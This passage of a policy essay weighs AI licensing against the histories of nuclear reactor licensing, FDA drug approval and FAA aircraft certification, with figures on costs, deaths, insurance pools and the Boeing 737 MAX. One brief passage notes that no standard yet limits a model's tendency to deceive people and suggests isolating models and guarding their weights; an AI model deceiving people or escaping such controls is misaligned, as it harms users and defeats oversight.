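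A statute would probably reduce political pressure but not end it, because officials who can hold up a company's most valuable product have influence over that company even when they follow the rules. But a law could require them to treat equally capable models alike and publish their reasons, and a judge could then compare Fable's case with GPT-5.5's. The events of June are therefore a strong argument against improvised licensing. They are much weaker evidence on whether a well-designed system would be worthwhile, since officials held back only two developers' models, and only for a few weeks.

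### The September accord

The administration's next arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was also voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on September 29. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026).

On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). This is more open than the August framework, since the public knows which companies have agreed and when they have to act. The commitments are voluntary, although after June a company might hesitate to ignore them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027,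 a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

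## What nuclear power shows

American officials improvised their control of frontier models in 2026, but they have licensed nuclear reactors since the 1950s. Supporters of AI licensing point to the safety record of those reactors. Opponents say regulation made nuclear power so expensive that the country burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. Both could be right, because the same rules may have made reactors safe and limited how many were built.

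### How a reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two main routes to a licence. About 98% of the plants operating in the United States took the older one, according to the think tank Third Way. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes its two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a safety analysis that covers the design, the site and the plant's response to various accidents. NRC staff check this against the regulations and study the environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, does its own review. A three-member board then holds a compulsory public hearing, which members of the public can ask to join as full parties. To run the finished plant, the company needs a separate operating licence, which requires another review by the staff and the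 committee.

A company on this route can spend billions before it knows whether it may operate the plant. Like Austria's reactor at Zwentendorf, the Shoreham plant on Long Island never went into commercial use. It cost about $6 billion, but it didn't open because state and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which authorises construction and lists in advance the tests the finished plant must pass. A company can also get a site or a standard design approved beforehand, and opponents generally can't reopen those questions later.

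### An agency that promoted what it policed

A 1954 law required the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, to help private companies build a nuclear industry and also to protect the public from that industry. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the commission that the worst accident at a reactor that was fairly small by later standards could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. An update in the mid-1960s considered larger reactors and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The commission did not release it until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that it had enough evidence that emergency cooling systems would stop a reactor core from melting.

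Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to the new NRC, and reactor development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The split did not immediately produce a tough regulator, partly because the NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. In 1979, half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, and a presidential commission then found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

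### Did regulation make reactors unaffordable?

No reactor that a company first proposed to the NRC after its founding started up until 2023, and critics often blame the agency. American reactors certainly became much more expensive. Engineers usually expect a product to get cheaper with practice, and they measure this with a learning rate, the share by which its cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the total built so far, the learning rate is

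1 − 2^(−b).

Forecasts for nuclear power assume learning rates of 1% to 10%, meaning that costs fall by that much with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied 107 American plants and found a rate of −115%, so costs rose to 2.15 times their previous level with each doubling. Repeating a standard design didn't usually help, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four designs they examined.

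Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. A database last updated in 1988 for the Energy Department lists several causes: a growing number of safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, work that had to be redone, poor planning and low morale. These problems made one another worse, so it is hard to say how much of the increase each one caused.

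Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs for one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30% of the rise to safety staff interrupting construction, another 30% to research and development, and the rest to other causes of falling productivity, such as crews waiting for tools. The building made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant. They also depend on how the team classified each cause. For example, the team counted slowdowns from new quality-assurance standards and a redesign partly meant to improve safety as research and development. Safety requirements, broadly defined, therefore probably caused more than 30% of the increase.

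*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a reactor entering service in 1987. A well-run project cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, while a typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98. In the model, the regulator caused 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the delay, and the design and management team caused 41% of the extra cost. The model assumes that the regulator was to blame whenever crews had to redo work because the design was incomplete, which may overstate the regulator's share. But it leaves out the cost of rules that both projects had to meet, so the 22% mainly measures the disruption regulators caused during construction, and the full cost of regulation could be much larger.

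Comparing countries also tests the claim. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs rose sharply in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that there was "no inherent cost escalation trend". In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, one of the co-authors blames the American increase on delays after Three Mile Island to plants then under construction, about a third of the country's fleet.

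Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if a company built the plant in one night. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion overnight, and the company spends the money evenly and pays 7% interest. The total is about $6 billion with five years of construction and a little over $7 billion with ten. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the expense that a slow regulator or builder can add.

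They also criticised the data. The study's French figures totalled €73 billion, but would have totalled €106 billion with interest and some engineering costs that French auditors had left out. Of the seven countries, only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern era, and its national utility supplied the figures without an independent audit. In the United States, 40% of cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident.

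The critics seem right that costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s on. There is stronger evidence that they rose much faster in the United States, but it doesn't prove that American regulation was the reason. France and South Korea also license reactors, and each had one dominant utility that built similar plants one after another, while dozens of American utilities ordered their own.

The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, used a standard design and received the combined licence in 2012. They started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and another recent project placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Regulation also caused some of the trouble at Vogtle, where delays in getting approvals led to an $800 million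 dispute between the owners and contractors. Regulation seems to have made American reactors considerably more expensive, especially when the rules changed during construction, but cheaper regulation alone would not have made them affordable.

### Deaths from reactors and from coal

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site, has compiled estimates of how many people each source of electricity kills through accidents and air pollution. A large reactor produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, and her estimates can be used to compare the deaths that other sources would cause by producing the same amount.

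| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths a year for one large reactor's output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Oil | 18.4 | 145 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 10 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and most of the deaths in it come from the stress of the Fukushima evacuation. The number of cancers that Chernobyl will cause is very uncertain. If it causes 16,000 cancers, one of the higher published estimates for Europe, and all are fatal, the nuclear rate rises to about 0.2, which is still less than a hundredth of the rate for coal. The coal figure comes from European plants about twenty years ago, and a modern plant with good filters kills fewer people.

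A rule that delays one reactor by a year has to prevent about 190 deaths to be worth it if coal replaces its power, or about 20 if gas does. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that closing reactors in Germany after Fukushima led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from burning more coal.

Nuclear power's low death rate is strong evidence that countries lost lives by building too few reactors, but much weaker evidence that reactors would have been as safe with fewer rules, because it comes largely from plants that had to follow those rules. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building, and American regulators would not have licensed it.

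### Rewriting the nuclear rules

A regulator responsible only for safety has a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident but not for the coal smoke that people breathe while a reactor waits for approval. Congress tried to correct this with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to adopt a mission statement that commits it to regulating efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. According to NRC (2026), the agency adopted a new statement in January 2025 that includes "enabling" nuclear technology as part of its role.

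In May 2025 President Trump gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to overhaul its rules (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The agency planned 27 sets of changes and had completed five by May 2026. One purpose is to approve new reactors within 18 months, rather than the several years it used to take. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would continue well into 2027, and that the NRC would take longer to review a reactor if safety required it (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

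Some of the changes affect safety directly. Companies currently have to keep radiation as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can, on the assumption that any extra radiation, however small the dose, adds some risk of cancer. The NRC has proposed dropping this requirement (Pappas, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, 2026). The effect of small doses is very hard to measure, so neither side can easily prove its case. The physicist Frank von Hippel objects that the administration is giving prominence to a fringe theory that low doses are good for people (*The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, 2026). In November the NRC also announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on significant safety issues and "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines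 Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the president's orders compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now send rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh denies this and says the NRC still makes its own decisions. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power data centres. Asking a regulator to consider a technology's benefits is reasonable, but giving it a president's target for expanding the industry is quite different.

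### A shared insurance pool

Companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability at $560 million per accident. Private insurers covered $60 million of that, and the government covered the rest. The cap was less than a tenth of the $7 billion in damage estimated in the Brookhaven study. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool funded by all the operators, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

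| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The damaged plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Shared pool | All 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |

Operators pay into the pool only after an accident. If the accident is serious, they also give up most of their legal defences, so they face something close to strict liability. If the damage exceeds the total of about $16.3 billion, Congress has to decide whether to provide more. No accident covered by the scheme has exceeded that total. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island. The law now runs until the end of 2065.

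Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure the public against damage above it. In 2023 Japan's government expected compensation for Fukushima to reach ¥9.2 trillion, more than $60 billion at the time and almost four times the American maximum. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Fukushima or Chernobyl in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the roughly $47 billion above the cap comes to an expected loss of $4.7 million a year for each reactor, or about 0.06 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor. The cap is therefore a subsidy, though probably a small one unless American reactors are much more dangerous than reactors worldwide have been. The cap may have mattered far more in 1957, when some companies would not have built reactors without it.

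If one reactor did $10 billion of damage, its owner would owe the pool about $100 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor. The owner would also lose an expensive plant, but the pool itself does little to punish carelessness. But it gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance.

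A similar pool for AI would partly solve the problem in the earlier example, where a developer would not buy a $200 million precaution that made a $50 billion accident 0.6 percentage points less likely. Suppose five developers had to share the damage equally. Victims would get the full $50 billion, but the precaution would save the developer only $60 million, half as much as under strict liability without a pool. It would save the five together $300 million, so the other four would have good reason to insist on it or help pay for it. To do so, they would need to be able to inspect a competitor's work, which none of them would welcome. Companies that publish open-weight models from abroad would probably stay outside the pool.

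### From the Baruch Plan to inspections

The United States first tried to control nuclear technology through the United Nations. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no country could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

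The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all bombs destroyed before controls began. The American plan would have let the United States keep its monopoly while inspectors searched Soviet territory, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what anyone else was doing. A UN commission approved Baruch's proposal in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An agreement on superintelligence between the United States and China would raise the same question of who stops first, especially if one of them was well ahead.

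Governments later settled for a less ambitious system of inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors compare records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

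The system has failed badly at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. After the programme came to light in 1991, the agency asked countries to accept wider inspections. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. Still, President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Inspections probably helped limit the spread, along with American promises to defend allies that did not build bombs.

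Scientists also tried keeping their knowledge secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that physicists in the United States withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Mark and Scher think American law on nuclear secrets could be a model for classifying dangerous AI research. The graphite episode gives their proposal some support, but only a few physicists had to keep that secret, and only for a few years, and Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design despite the secrecy around it.

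### How far the comparison holds

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb possible. Chips are the closest equivalent, and inspectors could count them in much the same way. But millions of chips do ordinary work, and they don't give off detectable radiation. Model weights fit the comparison much worse. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors will find it missing, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA might therefore stop a country from secretly training a very large model, but it could not account for every copy of an existing one.

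Reactor regulators can also set precise standards because engineers understand the physics. For example, the NRC requires the metal around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F if a large pipe breaks. Nobody can yet set such a limit on a model's tendency to deceive people. Regulators in the 1950s knew much less about reactor accidents, and they relied on remote sites and containment buildings to limit the damage if their calculations were wrong. That approach suits AI better than modern reactor standards do. Mark and Scher suggest isolating models from outside networks and preventing the theft of their weights, and a regulator can check both without understanding how a model works internally.

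A reactor stays in one place and runs for decades, so an 18-month review takes up a small part of its life. The same review would outlast the months in which a frontier model earns most of its money. People could also run thousands of copies of a faulty model on the day of its release. An AI regulator would therefore have to work much faster than the NRC. It might borrow from the combined licence by fixing the tests before training began and changing them during the project only for a serious new danger. A developer would then know what its model had to pass, and would avoid the rework that made American reactors expensive.

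Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the same conflict could arise with AI. The three December bills in Congress would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American businesses grow and sell abroad. An official there might have to hold back a model that colleagues were promoting to foreign buyers. A separate agency would avoid that conflict, and Congress could still require it to count the benefits lost to delay, as the ADVANCE Act does for nuclear power.

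Those losses are harder to count for AI. Researchers can compare estimated deaths from coal with the record from thousands of reactor-years, and even the worst reactor accident would leave most of the world unharmed. Frontier models have been in use for only a few years, and some experts think the worst AI accident could kill everyone. The nuclear record is a good reason to ask what people will use, or go without, while a model waits for approval, but regulators can't use it to determine how long the wait should be.

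## What medicines and aircraft show

People who want licensing for AI usually have one of two American agencies in mind, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Drug regulators have argued for decades about how long a product should wait for approval, and economists have tried to count both the patients who die waiting and those who die from bad drugs. Aircraft regulators have a different problem, which is that manufacturers understand their aircraft far better than the regulators do.

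### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a promising compound starts with laboratory and animal tests, which most compounds fail. Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) reports that 5,000 to 10,000 compounds fail for each drug the FDA approves. The company then sends the FDA its results and a plan for testing the drug on people, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The human trials proceed in phases.

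| Phase | Who takes the drug | Main question | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | What dose is safe? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat a placebo or an existing drug? | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Does it do harm that earlier trials missed? | |

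At those rates, about six of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The company then submits all its data, and FDA staff aim to decide within about ten months, or six for drugs that promise a major improvement. They approve a drug for a particular use and agree on the wording of its label with the company. Once the drug is on sale, the company has to report side effects, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw approval. In his June essay for Anthropic, Amodei estimates that a typical drug spends seven or eight years in this process.

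### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. The year before, more than 100 people had died after a manufacturer dissolved a common antibiotic in a poisonous liquid and checked only the mixture's taste, look and smell. But the law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular abroad. The FDA had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). One reviewer, Kelsey, kept asking Merrell for better evidence. She thought the company hadn't proved the drug safe, though she didn't necessarily think it was dangerous. By the end of 1961, foreign doctors had connected thalidomide with severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000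 children around the world. In the United States, Merrell had given the drug to about 20,000 patients in experiments that the law barely regulated. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 affected births there.

Congress responded in October 1962 by unanimously passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Requiring proof that drugs worked was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high drug prices and exaggerated advertising since 1959. The scandal gave his bill the support it had lacked, and Congress added new safety provisions to it.

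An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think the FDA would have approved thalidomide even under the 1962 rules. The usual laboratory rodents didn't develop birth defects, and trials at the time might have been too small to reveal them. If so, Kelsey's delay saved American children mainly because the defects appeared in other countries, where people were already taking the drug. Delaying a frontier model would produce much less evidence of harm, because nobody else would be using it unless the developer released it gradually.

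### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can do harm by approving an unsafe product or by delaying a beneficial one. Suppose a new heart drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and a review takes six months. The delay leads to 5,000 deaths, so the review has to prevent at least that many to avoid a net loss of life.

Of course, the regulator doesn't know beforehand whether the drug is good. Let p be the chance that it is harmful, H the number of people it would then kill before anyone withdrew it, and d the chance that the review catches the problem. If a good drug saves B lives a year and the review takes T years, the review saves lives on balance when

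p · d · H > (1 − p) · B · T.

If a harmful drug would kill 50,000 people and a six-month review catches 80% of harmful drugs, the review is worthwhile in the following cases.

| Lives a good drug would save each year | Lives lost to the delay | Review is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.12% |

Most new drugs save far fewer than 10,000 lives, so a careful review is usually easy to justify. A faster review makes sense for the few that could save many.

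Like nuclear regulators, drug officials have more reason to fear approving something harmful than delaying something useful. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said the agency could not find any hearing in its history that investigated a failure to approve a drug.

### Peltzman's count of missing drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients lost because of the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 41 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To rule out other causes, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962 as well, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. A comparison with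 Britain also suggested that the law was responsible, since the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

Patients lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, they would have given up on the new drugs after a few years' experience. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had an 8.3% share of their markets both one year and four years after their introduction. He concluded that the law had prevented very little waste and kept many valuable drugs off the market, at a net cost equal to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

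The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. Many patients get better whatever they take, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. Expert panels later reviewed the drugs that companies had introduced between 1938 and 1962, and the FDA concluded that about a third were ineffective. Peltzman's equation also rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs a year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation accounts for that fall, but he used data from those same years to build it. The paper also leaves out any gains in safety.

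The FDA's reply was not good either. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes Senate hearings in 1973 at which officials said the number of important new drugs had not fallen. When senators pressed Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans lacked, he mentioned practolol, a British heart drug. British doctors later found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. But the FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block them distrusted the companies and believed there were already enough drugs. In 1974 the agency took back its claim that Americans were missing nothing.

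Peltzman was probably right that the law kept some useful drugs from patients. His estimate of the net loss is much less certain, because it depends on the assumption that doctors knew which drugs worked.

### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Review times roughly halved over the following decade. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, cites a 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, which estimated that earlier access was worth at least 140,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

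In another 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker examined when the FDA had approved each new drug between 1950 and 2004. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that approvals clustered just before the review deadlines, and that companies later had to withdraw the drugs approved then for safety reasons several times as often as others. FDA analysts disputed some of the data, and the team corrected it but stood by its main conclusion.

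Both studies could be right. Extra reviewers can speed up every decision, while a fixed deadline may push officials to approve hard cases before they have finished reviewing them. An AI agency with 30 days for each model and too few testers would be under the same pressure. If Congress wants faster decisions, it should fund more staff before it sets deadlines.

Fees also give the industry some influence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that the FDA has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies whose products it reviews. Fees haven't guaranteed enough staff either. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reports that the agency is still short of people after a mass departure in 2025. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that the evidence behind approvals has also become thinner. Since 2017, new drugs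 have most often been supported by one study.

### A different standard for each disease

The FDA normally wants trials designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. It uses roughly the same figure for a cancer that kills within months and for one that patients can live with for decades. In "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" (2019), the economist Andrew Lo, with Leah Isakov and Vahid Montazerhodjat, calculated what the figure should be for 25 deadly diseases. They weighed the side effects of approving a useless drug against the continued illness and death from rejecting a good one, and looked for the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

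For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was 24% to 28%, about ten times the FDA's usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the FDA's. If the cost estimates are right, the agency is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to treat a model that might help someone make a pathogen more strictly than one that might give bad tax advice. But a dying patient's eagerness to try a risky drug can justify a lenient standard because the patient bears most of the risk. An AI customer's eagerness can't justify leniency in the same way, since much of the risk can fall on other people.

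### What the trials of Vioxx missed

Even carefully run drug trials can miss serious harm. If a side effect occurs in a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of the n patients in a trial has it is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the side effect occurs in fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If 20 million people then take the drug, it could still harm nearly 20,000 of them.

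Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, was harder to judge because it caused heart attacks, which older people often have anyway. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a fast six-month review. About 5,000 people had taken it in Merck's studies, and the FDA saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that this was because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA and Merck did not add the finding to the label until 2002.

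In a trial of about 2,600 patients that tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, 46 of those taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those on a placebo. The gap appeared only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it, and a team led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease.

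A longer trial before approval might have caught this, but it would also have delayed the many drugs that turn out to be safe. Acting faster on the warning in 2000 would have had fewer drawbacks. But the FDA then had to negotiate label changes with the manufacturer, and Congress didn't give it the power to order them until 2007. The AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. An AI licensing law would need to give regulators strong powers after release as well as before it.

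### How the FAA approves an aircraft

Amodei thinks aircraft are a better model for AI, and Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its whole licensing scheme on them. A manufacturer with a new design agrees with the FAA on a certification basis, a list of the safety rules the aircraft has to meet, with extra conditions for any new technology. It then proposes how to show that the aircraft meets each requirement, such as by a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight. When it has satisfied them all, it gets a type certificate for the design. A separate production certificate covers the factory, as Mark and Scher explain. After that, the manufacturer has to report faults, and the FAA can order airlines to fix or ground the planes.

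According to *Certified Safe*, accidents killed only two people on American commercial passenger flights between 2010 and 2024, though there were more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but aircraft design did not cause the collision.

Unlike a drug regulator, the FAA can usefully estimate the risk of very rare disasters. It wants any failure that would destroy the plane to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No one can test that directly, since a fleet of 1,000 planes flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Instead, engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the plane has two that fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

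### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of a plane from the 1960s, with larger engines that could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' input and relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots lost control of both planes, and 346 people died.

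Boeing had treated an MCAS error as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. Boeing first told the agency that MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA engineers involved didn't find out until after the first crash.

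Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS from looking like something new, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. A House committee later found a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents, all Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA also moved slowly after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the flaw, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency sent instructions to pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, later than China and Europe did, and kept it out of service for 20 months.

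The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the disaster. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that it would need 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But delegation works only if the regulator can still notice when the manufacturer is wrong. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who does checks on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

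### Lessons for AI auditors

The independent verification organisations proposed in the July FRONTIER Act would be in a better position than the Boeing employees who checked their own company's work and answered to its managers. But the FAA also relied on Boeing to tell it what had changed, and independence wouldn't solve that problem. A developer that updates its model every week would release about 26 updates between an auditor's six-monthly reports. The developer should have to tell the auditor at once when it gives a model new tools or more freedom to act, as Boeing should have told the FAA when it made MCAS stronger.

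A lighter process for minor updates would give AI developers a reason to call a new model a minor update. Boeing had a similar incentive with the MAX, which counted as a version of an existing plane, so many of its unchanged parts didn't have to meet the newest rules. Regulators could avoid this by basing eligibility for the lighter process on the model's test results rather than on what the developer calls it.

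The government also needs enough testers of its own to repeat some of the auditors' work. This would cost far less than in aviation, because there are only about five frontier developers. A few dozen good engineers could be enough if they had full access to the models and the power to stop a release after the first serious accident.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Besides the fixed chemistry that Lyons pointed out, a drug has a defined use and a result that doctors can measure. Some AI products are similar. A program that looks for breast cancer in X-rays does one job, and researchers can count the cancers it misses. The FDA already reviews such programs as medical devices. The AI Now Institute, whose report drew on a workshop with doctors, former officials and computer scientists, concludes that FDA-style approval fits these applications best. It doubts that anyone could list in advance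 the possible harms of the general-purpose models they are built on, and suggests that financial regulators, who watch for risks to the whole system, may be a better guide for those models.

The institute also wants AI regulators to check whether a product works, because they can't weigh its risks against benefits that no one has measured. That makes sense for software that screens job applicants, who have no say in whether an employer uses it and can't tell if it judges them accurately. It makes less sense for a coding assistant, because a programmer finds out within minutes if the code doesn't run, whereas patients may take a useless drug for years. For frontier models, a licensing agency could reasonably let customers judge most aspects of quality and concentrate on danger to other people.

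One part of drug regulation, the demand for evidence, does apply well to AI. Before companies needed approval, they had little reason to study how their drugs worked, and the FDA's demand for evidence produced much of what we know about this. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating their own models. A licensing agency could reverse that incentive, because a company that hadn't looked for a danger would have no evidence to submit and so couldn't sell its model.

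People may also turn to something worse while they wait for a product to be approved. Mulligan argues that studies of drug regulation should count the harm from untested remedies that patients use before the FDA approves a better one. Similarly, a business that can't get an approved model may download an open-weight one with no safeguards. This is an argument for deciding quickly and for covering open-weight models in the same law.

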